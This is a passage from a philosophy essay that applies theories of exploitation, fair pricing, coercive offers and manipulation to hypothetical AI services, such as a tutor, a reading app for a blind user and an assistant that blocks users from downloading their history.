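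To decide that, we need a measure of excess, and the duty as worded doesn't include one. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that the café's price is similar to what other customers pay and far below what thirsty hikers would accept. Comparing it with what other customers pay relies on the market again. So Valdman avoids the used-car problem but may still need something like Wertheimer's price to judge the remaining cases.

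It is also unclear when a refusal counts as reasonable. Failing an exam is much less serious than dying of thirst, but a student who fails could lose her place at college. A strict reading of the condition would cover very few AI users, while a loose one would cover anyone who would find it inconvenient to cancel.

Malmqvist and Szigeti also object that Valdman doesn't explain why we have this duty. Defenders of the nonworseness claim would want an explanation.

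Still, the condition about refusal lets Valdman avoid calling most unfair prices exploitative. This is useful because, as Ferguson points out, few actual prices match any standard of fairness exactly, so exploitation would be everywhere if every unfair price were exploitative. But the condition also means he wouldn't call it exploitation if a company overcharged millions of people by a few dollars each, as long as they could all reasonably do without the service.

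### Services that are expensive to build and cheap to provide

All of these standards are hard to apply to AI services, because building a system costs a lot and serving one more user costs relatively little. Suppose that building and maintaining the tutor costs $1 million a month, on top of the $10 for each student. The company's break-even price then depends on how many subscribers it has.

| Subscribers | Share of fixed costs per student | Break-even price |
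| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $11 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $20 |
| 50,000 | $20 | $30 |
| 12,500 | $80 | $90 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $110 |

The $20 price therefore assumes that each company has about 100,000 students. In textbook competition, many small sellers push the price down towards the cost of serving one more customer, which here is $10. No company could recover its fixed costs at that price. If there are only 100,000 students in total and ten companies share them equally, each company needs $110 a month from each student, which is more than our student would pay. So if we find her fair price by imagining a market with many sellers, that market may be unable to supply her with a tutor.

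Richard makes a related objection about labour. He imagines two factories. In the first, the owners hire workers in the usual way. In the second, workers rent a place on the assembly line each day, buy half-finished goods from the person before them and sell them on to the person after them. The second factory has far more competition, but the haggling would make it so unproductive that everyone would end up poorer. Richard concludes that if more competition makes prices fairer, then fairness and efficiency can conflict. The tutor companies are a simpler case of this conflict, since dividing the students among more companies raises the cost of teaching each student.

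We could keep the more plausible part of Wertheimer's idea without requiring many sellers. The stranded motorist was protected because someone else could undercut a greedy rescuer. So we might ask what a company would charge if a rival with the same costs could take all its customers by charging less. A single company with 100,000 students could then charge no more than about $20.

This replaces a question about an imaginary market with an easier one about costs, though it is still difficult to answer. Some attempts to build a tutor will fail, and investors won't pay for any of them unless the successes make up for the failures. If a successful company therefore has to recover $2 million a month instead of $1 million, the break-even price for 100,000 students is $30. Many companies also use one AI model in several products. If the same model runs a tutor, a coding assistant and a search engine,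 there may be no single correct way to decide how much of its cost the students should bear.

Equal division and the Nash solution depend on the same choices. If the least the operator would accept is the $10 it costs to serve one more student, the equal-split price is $55. If its minimum is $20 because it also has to cover her share of the fixed costs, the surplus is $80 and the equal-split price is $60. The $10 minimum makes sense for a single sale, since the operator pays the fixed costs whether or not this student subscribes, while the $20 minimum makes sense when we judge the service as a whole. Both standards also require an estimate of the most that each student would pay. A company may be able to make that estimate from her data, but she will find it hard to check.

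Competition authorities already face similar difficulties. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits unfair, excessive pricing. Kianzad writes in *From Just Price to Resilient Markets* that traditional enforcement, including cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, often leads to long investigations and struggles to keep up with digital markets. The tutor's price and the version the student was using could easily change before an investigation into that price ended.

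For services that charge money, a version of Wertheimer's standard based on costs and on the prices of comparable services still seems the most usable of the four. It doesn't require anyone to know how much a particular student values her tutor, and it doesn't imply that she treats the operator unfairly by getting a bargain. It will usually support a range of prices. If similar tutors sell for between $20 and $30, a company that charges $90 would need to justify the difference. An excessive price matters most for customers who can't reasonably leave, and Valdman's condition helps to identify them.

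If there are no similar tutors, the student can't judge the $90 quote without knowing about the operator's business. The operator would just break even with 12,500 subscribers, but with 100,000 it would be charging her $70 a month more than it needs to cover its costs.

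## The views that the wrong is injustice, power or disrespect

The student could learn from the operator's accounts whether $90 covers its costs, but not why the free rival she used last year has disappeared, what the operator could do to her if she complained, or whether anyone there thinks of her as more than a source of revenue. Some philosophers think such questions matter more than how the deal splits the surplus. They disagree about whether the wrong is an injustice, an abuse of power or a lack of respect.

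### Gaining from an earlier injustice

Steiner explains his theory with an auction, which Ferguson discusses in *The Paradox of Exploitation*. Two people want to buy what a third is selling. One would have made the higher bid but can't because of an earlier violation of someone's rights, such as the theft of the bidder's money, so the other wins at a lower price. Steiner holds that the winner, even if uninvolved in the theft, exploits the seller to the extent that she gets less than she would have without the violation.

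Ferguson turns this into four conditions for a deal that both sides enter voluntarily:

1. At some point in the history leading up to the deal, someone violated property rights and nobody has put it right.
2. Without the violation, the same two parties could have made a different deal.
3. The victim would have preferred that other deal.
4. The exploiter prefers the actual one.

Suppose a hacker destroys the free rival that was worth $70 a month to the student, and the operator raises its price from $20 to $55. All four conditions hold, and the operator exploits her by the extra $35, though it may not know why its rival vanished. *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* (Steiner 2017) argues that people can exploit others without intending to, because exploitation is a form of injustice.

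On Steiner's view, the same $55 would not be exploitative if the rival had just run out of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a wage of $2 an hour. On this view, an employer who pays it exploits the worker if somebody unjustly closed off her other jobs, but not if she earns $2 because her skills aren't worth much to anyone, even if $2 is too little to live on and the employer could easily pay more.

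Steiner's verdicts, like Ferguson's correction to the Nash price, depend on a theory of rights. If the operator bought the rival from willing owners and shut it down, it violated nobody's property rights. Someone who thinks customers have a right not to have their alternatives bought up would reach the opposite verdict on the same $55.

Another difficulty is that some deals happen only because of the injustice. Ferguson imagines a woman who lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and would work only for more than $40,000, which no employer will pay. If a thief takes the investment, she may have to accept a job that pays less, but without the theft she wouldn't have had a job at all, so there is no better deal to compare hers with.

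The same thing could happen to a student who valued the free rival at $95. She would have paid at most $5 for the operator's tutor, which costs $10 to provide, so she and the operator would never have dealt. After the hacking she pays $55. She has lost $50 a month, more than the first student, but the second condition fails, so she isn't exploited under Steiner's theory as Ferguson states it.

Dropping that condition and asking only whether the operator gained from the injustice and the student lost would count too many cases as exploitation. Zwolinski describes a contractor who charges the normal market price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from a crime against the owner without exploiting him. Likewise, an operator that has always charged everyone $20 might gain a new subscriber because of the hacking. She is $15 worse off than before and the operator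 is $10 better off, but it is hard to see what the operator did wrong. The injustice seems to matter most when the operator uses it to get better terms.

### When people cause their own need

Zwolinski also denies that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. If someone gets stranded in the desert through her own bad planning, and a rescuer demands everything she owns, the rescuer exploits her. In his view, the rescuer's terms make this exploitation, regardless of how she got stranded.

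Vrousalis makes the same point with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper lazes about and has nothing to eat by January. Without a deal, the grasshopper's welfare would be 2, which is misery, and the ant's would be 3, which is just enough. The ant sells the grasshopper some food at a very high price, which leaves the grasshopper with 3 and the ant with 12. Even then, the ant has less than it deserves relative to the grasshopper, given how hard it worked. Vrousalis still thinks the ant exploits the grasshopper, because it preys on someone weak when it could help without becoming worse off.

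According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the two main replies from defenders of the injustice view is to widen the idea of injustice. If justice requires us to rescue people who fall overboard by accident, then threatening to leave them there is itself an injustice, even though nobody pushed them. This reply works less well for someone who jumped. We would have to say either that justice protects her from the results of her own choice or that she did herself an injustice, which stretches the meaning of the word.

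The other reply is to accept that charging someone a lot isn't exploitation if she caused her own trouble. This is less harsh than it sounds if we separate, as Serena Olsaretti does, a person's responsibility for a choice from the consequences she should bear for it. A student who ignored the tutor all term and wants it the week before her exams may have to pay more than students who signed up in September, but it doesn't follow that the operator may charge her whatever she can raise.

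That compromise seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Zwolinski. If there is a limit on what the operator may charge a student whom nobody has wronged, that limit can't come from an earlier violation of her rights.

### Roemer's withdrawal test

Roemer (1985), in *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, proposed thinking of exploitation as the result of injustice in how a whole society distributes productive assets, such as land and machinery. Karl Marx had instead measured exploitation by unpaid labour. If a worker's wage is worth six hours of labour and she works for twelve, she works six hours for nothing.

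To detect it, he imagines groups leaving society and taking property with them. In the version that Roemer gives in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, one group exploits another under three conditions:

1. The exploited group would be better off if it left with its per capita share of society's transferable productive assets.
2. The exploiting group would be worse off if it left with its own per capita share.
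3. The exploiting group would be worse off if the exploited group left with only what it already owns.

The test identifies different kinds of exploitation depending on what people may take with them when they leave. Feudal serfs would have been better off leaving with only their own land and labour, because they would no longer have had to work for a lord. A more demanding version also shares out the benefits of talents and skills. People can therefore agree on the test's structure but disagree about whether capitalism passes it.

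For AI, the result of the test depends largely on who owns the data centres and the models. If the users of AI tutors left with an equal share of these, they could run a tutor at cost, and the present owners would lose their profits. The owners would also lose if the users left with only their own savings, because the owners would have fewer customers. The price of any one subscription hardly matters, since a student with a large holding of AI shares might belong to the exploiting group while paying $90, and one who owns nothing might belong to the exploited group while paying $20.

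A test about groups can give odd results when the groups barely deal with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jon Elster in which two groups have equal assets and never trade. One group consists of puritans who work hard only because they can see the other group, which is lazy and which they believe is damned. The lazy group works short hours because it mistakenly thinks long hours are what make the puritans so grim. Elster says that if the lazy group withdrew, it would be better off and the puritans would be worse off, so the puritans would count as exploiters. An early version of the test avoided this result by requiring the exploiters to dominate the other group. Will Kymlicka objected that this condition had nothing to do with the distribution of assets, which the test was supposed to be about, and Roemer admitted that his idea of dominance was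 unclear.

Roemer later abandoned another of the test's verdicts, as Vrousalis (2019) recounts in *How exploiters dominate*. Rich has three units of capital and Poor has one, though each should have two. Poor only wants to get by and write poetry, so he pays Rich a wage to work with Poor's capital and lives on the rest of what it produces. The test implies that Rich exploits Poor, even though Rich is doing the work. To avoid this result, Roemer required the exploiter to gain from the other person's labour. Vrousalis asks why labour should matter if the problem is who owns what. He suspects that Roemer was responding instead to who serves whom and why.

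### Profiting from power over someone

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, defines exploitation as using another's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit from them. He distinguishes being vulnerable to someone from being vulnerable only to harm, as villagers beside a volcano are. A person at the bottom of a pit is vulnerable to the only passer-by with a rope, because she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he can choose to withhold it.

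Doctors, teachers and coaches can have power over people without wronging them. In *How exploiters dominate*, Vrousalis says that when things go well, a patient takes her medicine for the sake of her health and not because of what the doctor could do to her. A highwayman wants the traveller to hand over her money because he has a gun. He dominates her by making his power her reason for acting, and people exploit others when they use domination to enrich themselves. If the highwayman lowers his gun at the last moment and leaves with nothing, he has dominated the traveller without exploiting her.

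Competition may not prevent exploitation. In one of Vrousalis's cases, two people find a woman in a pit. One offers to pull her out if she will work for him for the rest of her life at $2 a day, and the other makes the same offer at $1 a day. She accepts the $2 offer. The arrival of a second rescuer protected the stranded motorist in Wertheimer's example, but this woman still ends up as a servant.

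On this view, whether the operator exploits the student depends on why she accepts its terms. If she pays because the tutor explains calculus better than her textbook, her reason has nothing to do with the operator's power. But if she accepts a new fee because the operator could lock her out of two years of notes the night before an exam, she is responding to that power, even if the operator never threatens her. Vrousalis points out that a playground bully can profit from his power without hitting anyone, since other children do what he wants to avoid being hit. A user might likewise move to a more expensive plan without being told to, because she fears what would otherwise happen to her account.

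For Vrousalis, a seller can exploit a buyer even at a fair price, but only if the offer leaves the buyer at the seller's mercy. A man who overpays for a used car because he can't be bothered to shop around is not at the dealer's mercy, so on this view the dealer hasn't exploited him.

Richard Arneson objects that profiting from a need is not wrong if the terms are fair. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a man who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer. The seller controls something she needs and makes money from her hunger. But unless he overcharges her, or she lacks lunch because of some injustice, it is hard to find anything wrong with the sale. Arneson concludes that exploitation requires unfairness.

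Vrousalis (2016) replied that Arneson's own view misses some cases of exploitation and makes the concept redundant, since calling a deal exploitative would add nothing to calling it unfair. He also distinguished his view from the simpler view that gaining from someone's vulnerability is wrong, since selling lunch to a hungry person does not by itself make her a servant.

Arneson's position seems stronger for a single purchase. Every seller can withhold what he sells, so every buyer pays partly because of the seller's control. It is hard to say which of those payments amount to servitude without asking whether the terms are reasonable. But in a relationship that lasts for years, power matters in ways the current price may not reflect. Suppose a blind user pays $20 a month for an AI service that reads her letters, and she stops reporting its mistakes because she fears losing it. Even if the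 price is fair, she has grounds for complaint, although on Vrousalis's account the operator exploits her only if it gains from her fear.

Most people seem to care about both power and price. In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100 (maximally exploitative). Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Power that came from an injustice raised the ratings further, while bad luck and disrespectful attitudes mattered much less. Philosophers put slightly more weight on power than the public did, and slightly less on unequal outcomes and disrespect.

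The survey is good evidence about what people mean by "exploitation", but it can't show which features make a deal wrong. People might call a monopolist's high price exploitative because they think power is bad in itself, or because they take it as a sign that the price is unfair. The findings do count against defining the ordinary idea by power alone or by unequal gains alone. They fit better with a mixed view like Gilabert's in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, on which exploiters use their greater power to get others to benefit them more than those others ought to.

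### Making use of someone's weakness

Wood (1995), in an article also called *Exploitation*, holds that to exploit a person is to make use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He thinks most of us find this shameful to do and degrading to suffer. But he argues that it needn't be unjust, and that a society could be fundamentally just and still full of exploitation. He relies partly on John Stuart Mill's idea that people have a right to something only if society ought to protect them in having it. If protecting people from some kind of exploitation would burden society far too much, they have no right to that protection and suffer no injustice when they don't get it, though what happens to them may still be bad.

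Wood also holds that exploitation is objectionable even when people can and do consent to it. Zwolinski disagrees. Ferguson reports that Zwolinski thinks employers who profit from sweatshop workers do use them partly as a means, but that people do this to each other all the time, usually without harm. He thinks a real failure of respect involves using people without their free consent. So a student who understands and accepts the $90 offer would have no complaint on Zwolinski's view, but she might have one on Wood's if the operator relied on her panic about failing.

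Wood doesn't count every appeal to a weakness as exploitation of the person who has it. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that a film which exploits the public's bad taste also exploits the public. A companion app that charges lonely people for longer conversations is a more serious case, since loneliness affects much more of a person's life than a taste for bad films.

Even so, the view may count too many exchanges as exploitation. Surgeons make a living from other people's diseased livers, and gardeners from neglected patios. Vrousalis credits this objection to Arneson and accepts that it defeats the simple vulnerability view. AI tutors would be in the same position as the surgeons, because they make money from confused students.

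Goodin's account handles the surgeon better, because what he objects to is pressing one's advantage where that is inappropriate. A surgeon who charges the usual fee profits from illness without pressing any advantage. For Goodin, exploitation violates the norm of protecting the vulnerable, whatever the source of their vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Vrousalis between them give his conditions for a dependence that someone could exploit:

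- The relationship is unequal.
- The weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies.
- She depends on that particular supplier for it.
- The supplier can decide whether to provide it.

The blind user meets all four conditions. If she left, she couldn't read her post, and the operator would barely notice. A student who could switch to a good free rival doesn't meet the third condition, so the operator may bargain as hard as it likes with her. The conditions don't determine how much the operator may charge the blind user, though. To know whether it is pressing its advantage, we still need some idea of what it would charge if she could easily leave.

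### Meeting basic needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sample and Jeremy Snyder both think that other people's value as human beings gives us reason to help when their basic needs are unmet. In their view, exploiters fail to respect that value because they profit from those needs without making sure that the deal meets them. Sample adds that people fail to show respect when they profit from a past injustice, or when they buy and sell parts of a person's life that should not be for sale.

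The needs standard might limit what a company charges people who have little money for a subscription. Suppose a user has $50 a month left after rent and food. At $20 she can pay for the letter-reading service and still eat properly. At $90 she has to find another $40, probably from her food budget. A company can't easily know each customer's budget, but it could offer a cheaper plan for people on low incomes.

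One objection in the encyclopedia is that meeting basic needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair deal. Two very poor people can trade fairly although neither can meet the other's needs. A rich person can buy another rich person's yacht for an unfairly low price, although nobody's basic needs are at stake. Needs also don't determine the fair price in most ordinary sales. If you buy an apple from a poor stallholder, you surely don't have to pay enough to feed her for a year, and even enough to feed her for a day seems too much if she sells many apples.

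These objections are strong if the needs view is meant as a complete theory of fair exchange. They are weaker against the more modest claim that unfair deals are worse when they leave people without food, shelter or medicine, which the encyclopedia presents as plausible. If that claim is right, overcharging a comfortable student for a tutor is much less serious than overcharging a blind pensioner.

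A further objection is that duties to help the needy encourage people to take risks at others' expense. If the operator must give a discount to anyone who becomes desperate, a student has less reason to start studying early. She can gamble on passing without help and let the operator bear part of the cost if she is wrong. The person the duty protects can then exploit the person who has it. Ferguson sees this as a reason for the duty not to cover vulnerabilities that people are responsible for.

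The strength of this objection depends on how the need arose. A blind person who needs an app did not become blind to get a discount on it. Dependence on an AI service also tends to build up through ordinary use, as people store their records in it and forget how they managed before, and few of them can have become dependent because they expected the operator to go easy on them. The objection is much more convincing in the case of the student who skipped a term's work.

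### What they would say about a dependent user

Suppose the blind user's service once had a rival, and both charged $20. The rival disappears, and the operator raises its price to $55 although its costs haven't changed. She pays because she has no alternative.

Steiner would want to know what happened to the rival. Vrousalis would ask whether she pays because the operator can cut her off, which she does. Goodin would ask whether the operator is pressing its advantage over someone who depends on it, and Sample would ask what she has to give up to pay. Their verdicts would probably be these:

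| Situation | Steiner | Vrousalis | Goodin | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival went bankrupt, and she can afford $55 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hacker destroyed the rival, and she can afford $55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival went bankrupt, and she skips meals to pay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival went bankrupt, she can afford $55, and a lender forces the operator to raise the price | No | Yes | No | No |

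The last row reflects a disagreement between Vrousalis and Goodin. Goodin's conditions require the stronger party to have discretion, and an operator under orders from its lender has none, although the lender might. Vrousalis sees no contradiction in someone being forced to exploit another person.

Steiner's answers in the first and third rows are the hardest to accept. The user's situation is the same whether her alternative was hacked or went bankrupt, and going hungry to read her post seems to matter more than either cause. But his theory includes a claim that the others can leave out. If the rival was destroyed unlawfully, she lost a $20 price that she would otherwise still have, and she has a claim for the difference even if she is rich.

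### When the system leaves people with few choices

The student's college closed its tutoring centre because so few students still went. No one violated her rights by using an AI tutor instead, and the operator didn't ask the college to close anything. But she has fewer alternatives than before, so the operator can charge her more.

Accounts of structural exploitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, try to explain cases like this. For Maeve McKeown, exploitation is structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups to the advantage of more powerful ones. For Gabriel Wollner, it is structural when someone's position requires her to take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. A manager at the tutoring company might be in that position if her investors will replace her unless she charges dependent students as much as possible.

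Recent work also objects to theories that look only at single deals. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for defining exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice plays no part in explaining why it is wrong. *Exploitation in higher education* (2026) argues that more powerful people in universities tend to come out ahead in their dealings with less powerful people, and that this persists despite protest and widespread condemnation. Vrousalis goes further in *Exploitation as Domination*, arguing that capital is a title to control other people's capacity to work, which makes capitalism unjust even when everyone consents.

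Structural accounts help explain the student's $100 reservation price, which partly reflects her college's budget and what thousands of other students chose to do. But explaining how she became vulnerable doesn't identify who exploits her. As the encyclopedia points out, a system can make people vulnerable without gaining from it. The tutoring centre's closure gave the operator an opportunity, but the operator still decided what to charge her.

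## Coercive and seductive offers

Suppose the operator had persuaded the college to close its tutoring centre and then offered the student the tutor for $90 a month. Paying would still leave her better off than going without. But she could complain that the operator had forced her to accept, even if $90 were a fair price.

A coercive offer is said to force someone to accept because the person making it controls the acceptable alternatives or has wrongly removed them. A seductive offer involves no threat and gets someone to accept by playing on desire, impulse or attachment. Philosophers disagree about whether either kind makes consent less free.

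### Threats, offers and baselines

The modern debate began with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he thought that one person coerces another by credibly announcing a bad consequence for some action and so deterring them from it. This definition fits threats and seems to leave out offers, but both have the same form, since someone proposes to do something if and only if the other person does something else. For example, a company selling a life-saving drug could say "Your money or your life" and be making an offer.

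A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than a baseline. Otherwise it is an offer. A robber who will hurt people for keeping their money is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is making an offer, because people who don't buy a holiday normally don't get one. The tutor at $90 is also an offer by this test, because a student who refuses it is no worse off than she was before.

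Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how he should be treated. Nozick also imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands an unpleasant favour as well. This looks like a threat because the addict expected to pay only $20, though the dealer has no duty to sell him drugs. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

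Expectations are a poor baseline for judging prices. By that baseline, if the operator raised the tutor's price from $20 to $90, the new price would count as a threat because it would leave the student worse off than she expected. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a worse offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), a set of course notes on his work, he compared a proposal with what would have happened if the person making it had never intervened.

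Frankfurt made an exception for sellers who have a buyer in their power. It applies when the buyer can't readily get the thing elsewhere, she needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and the seller demands an improper price. The blind user from the previous section could meet the first two conditions, but the third presupposes a standard of fair prices, as does Goodin's objection to pressing an advantage.

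### The lecherous millionaire

Joel Feinberg imagined a woman whose child will die without an operation that she can't afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for six months. If she refuses, he will do nothing and the child will die, just as if he had never made the offer.

Feinberg calls this a freedom-enhancing coercive offer. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), another set of course notes, explains the idea with his railway analogy. The woman is heading for a dead end, and the millionaire builds a new track that goes only where he wants. She is freer because she can now save her child, but he still coerces her because she has no other acceptable choice.

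This is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's own analysis of coercion, which requires the coercer to have intervened in the victim's options so that she can't both refuse and avoid the harm. The millionaire added an option and took none away. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee doesn't coerce a patient who has no alternative. The obvious difference between the two cases is what the millionaire demands in return, so the complaint is about his terms.

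Feinberg's view of consent is more helpful. He thinks consent is either valid or invalid, but voluntariness comes in degrees, and how much of it valid consent needs depends on the purpose of the consent. On this view, the woman's consent is voluntary enough to clear the millionaire of rape, but not enough to let him sue her if she leaves early. Someone could reject his verdict on rape and still accept the general point. By the same reasoning, an AI user might owe an operator for the month she has used without being bound by a two-year contract.

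Alan Wertheimer agrees that consent can be valid for one purpose and not for another. But he denies that the question of whether the millionaire is making a threat or an offer has a single right answer, because the answer depends on the baseline. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), from the same course, illustrates this with a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning. But if the man has a duty to rescue him for free, the swimmer is $10,000 worse off than he has a right to be.

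Wertheimer uses a moral baseline for coercion in general. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be, usually because the person making it would violate her rights. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, gives two cases that make this attractive. A private pharmacist sells a man medicine he urgently needs for a reasonable $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to hand out the medicine for free, demands $50 for himself from another man who needs it. Both buyers have little choice but to pay, but only the second seems to have a claim to his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine.

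On this view, as on Ferguson's, the operator coerces the student only if it threatens to do something it has no right to do, such as cutting her off without the notice it owes her. The drawback is that we have to work out what the operator owes her before we can say whether it coerces her.

### Closing off the alternatives

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) asks whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. If we first had to settle whether capitalism is just, calling it coercive would add nothing to that verdict. He thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so we should be able to identify it without first deciding who has which rights.

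His account of a coercive offer has three parts:

- The recipient would rather have the offer than not have it.
- She would strongly prefer to have started from some other situation, which was feasible.
- The person making the offer actively prevents her from being in that situation.

Zimmerman illustrates the last condition with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and then offers him a job much worse than those on the mainland. In a second version, the other owner reaches the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Both owners take advantage of his misfortune, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

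Less violent interference can also be coercive. In Zimmerman's view, someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to the sick at an outrageous price coerces them. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, the same person charging the same price would only be exploiting them. An operator that got the tutoring centre closed would be like the first seller, and one that merely benefited from the closure would be like the second.

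Joan McGregor disagrees that the cause matters so much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a stronger party can coerce a weaker one by taking advantage of her dependence when something seriously bad will otherwise happen to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia also suggests that the argument over coercive offers may be largely verbal, since the kidnapping coerces the victim and the job offer only takes advantage of it. Even so, Zimmerman's distinction affects what the victim is owed. The kidnapper owes the man on the beach a passage home, and a higher wage on the island wouldn't satisfy that claim.

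Garnett thinks that both sides of the dispute about rights are partly correct, because "coercion" can mean a wrong or a misfortune. He imagines someone in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price. The buyer didn't make the seller poor and owes him nothing, so the buyer may not have violated his rights. But it is still bad for the seller to have to serve another person's purposes to survive. Garnett adds that the seller would be just as coerced if he were paid a million dollars, though it would be much harder to claim that the buyer exploited him.

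### Irresistible offers and undue inducement

Feinberg arranged the ways of getting someone to act on a spectrum from most to least forceful:

| Technique | What happens to the person's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Compulsion | An alternative becomes impossible, as when someone locks a door |
| Coercion | A threat makes an alternative too costly |
| Manipulation and persuasion | The person's beliefs or preferences change |
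| Enticement | An attractive option appears |
| Simple request | Nothing changes except that someone has asked |

He held that only the more forceful techniques for getting someone to act make the action less voluntary, and he drew the line somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. If he is right, an offer that merely entices someone does not make her consent less voluntary, however attractive the offer is.

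But Feinberg also measured coercion by the pressure a person feels. He defined that pressure as how much worse the consequences of refusing would be for her than doing what the other person demands. According to the encyclopedia, an extremely tempting offer could then be coercive, since missing out on it might feel as bad as suffering a threatened harm.

Frankfurt accepts that some offers coerce in this way. His example is a man who would rather be famous than obscure but doesn't want that preference to govern him. Someone offers to make him famous, and he can't turn it down. Frankfurt thinks the offer coerces him because it arouses a desire that he can neither resist nor accept as his own. A man who was happy to be ambitious could find the same offer just as irresistible without being coerced.

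One objection is that people do terrible things for fame, money and love, and we don't usually accept great temptation as an excuse. Frankfurt's condition is strict enough to answer part of this objection, since most people who give in to temptation could have resisted. But the condition is very hard to apply from outside. A company can see that a customer keeps coming back, but not whether she could have stayed away or wishes she had.

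A similar dispute in research ethics concerns undue inducement, which means paying people so much to join a study that they accept risks they should refuse. The Belmont Report (1979), which shaped American rules on human research, distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat of harm, from undue influence, which involves an excessive or improper reward. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that the worry is misplaced if ethics committees do their job and reject studies with unreasonable risks, because generous payment then only attracts people to studies that are reasonable to join.

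That reply seems right about most volunteers, but a risk that is reasonable for them may be dangerous for someone who hides a heart condition to get paid. The amount of money matters in that case because it gives him a reason to lie. Checking volunteers for heart conditions would be better than paying everyone less. Lower pay would reduce the temptation to lie, but poor volunteers would then take the same risks for less money, which invites the complaint that researchers exploit them.

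### Seduction and manipulation

The literature on "coercive offers" goes back to the 1970s, but "seductive offer" doesn't seem to be an established term. Feinberg would call most such offers enticements, and Frankfurt would call some of them coercive. Philosophical work on seduction is often about sex. In *Ethical Seduction*, Tillman argues that seduction is in itself neither good nor bad, and points out that we sometimes want other people to sweep us off our feet. In *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction*, LaChance Adams also applies the word to advertisers, politicians and cult leaders, and notes that dictionaries associate it with trickery.

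Trickery is better left out of the definition, because "manipulation" already covers it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most theories of manipulation into three families. In the first, manipulators bypass a person's reasoning, often by influencing her in ways she doesn't notice. In the second, they trick people into false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. In the third, they put pressure on people that falls short of coercion, such as nagging. Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that manipulators get people to make mistakes, including acting against their own better judgement.

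Noggle's account, on which manipulation involves leading someone into a mistake, gives a workable boundary. A baker who lets the smell of fresh bread drift into the street makes a seductive offer. A hungry passer-by who buys a loaf and enjoys it has made no mistake, so the baker hasn't manipulated her. But suppose a regular customer has told the baker that he is trying to give up bread, and the baker waves a warm loaf at him every morning until he gives in. The baker is now relying on the customer to act against his own judgement.

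Manipulation can also wrong people who benefit from it. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. If harm were the only objection, there would be nothing to debate when a government or a doctor steers people towards choices that are good for them. So an operator can't answer a charge of manipulation just by showing that the user benefited.

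### An assistant that won't release a user's history

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for the basic plan of an AI assistant, which has stored two years of her notes and conversations. The operator removes the feature that lets users download their history, and a month later it offers her a better plan for $50. A rival sells an equally good plan for $25, but it would be much less useful to her without her history.

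| Option | Monthly value to her | Price | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on the basic plan | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| Upgrade | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Move to the rival without her history | $65 | $25 | $40 |
| Move to the rival with her history (now blocked) | $100 | $25 | $75 |

She upgrades, which leaves her $10 a month better off than staying on the basic plan. If she could still download her history, she would move to the rival and be another $25 a month better off.

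Zimmerman's prevention condition clearly holds, because the user could have left with her history until the operator removed the download feature. An operator that had never built the feature would be harder to accuse of coercion, because Zimmerman distinguishes preventing someone from getting what she wants from not providing it. The operator's motive may matter too. Zimmerman compares a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because he can prove it with one who brings it to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain, and thinks that only the second makes a coercive offer. Similarly, an operator that removed downloads to fix a security flaw would have a defence that would not be available to one that removed them to sell upgrades.

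Even so, the operator probably doesn't coerce her. Zimmerman thinks that coercion requires refusing to be considerably worse than complying, and he is unsure whether a man is coerced if he must hand over $199 or have ink thrown on his $200 blazer. This woman would lose only $10 a month by refusing to upgrade. She can easily say no, so her consent to the $50 plan is valid. Her remaining complaint is about the block, which costs her $25 a month whether or not $50 is a reasonable price for the plan.

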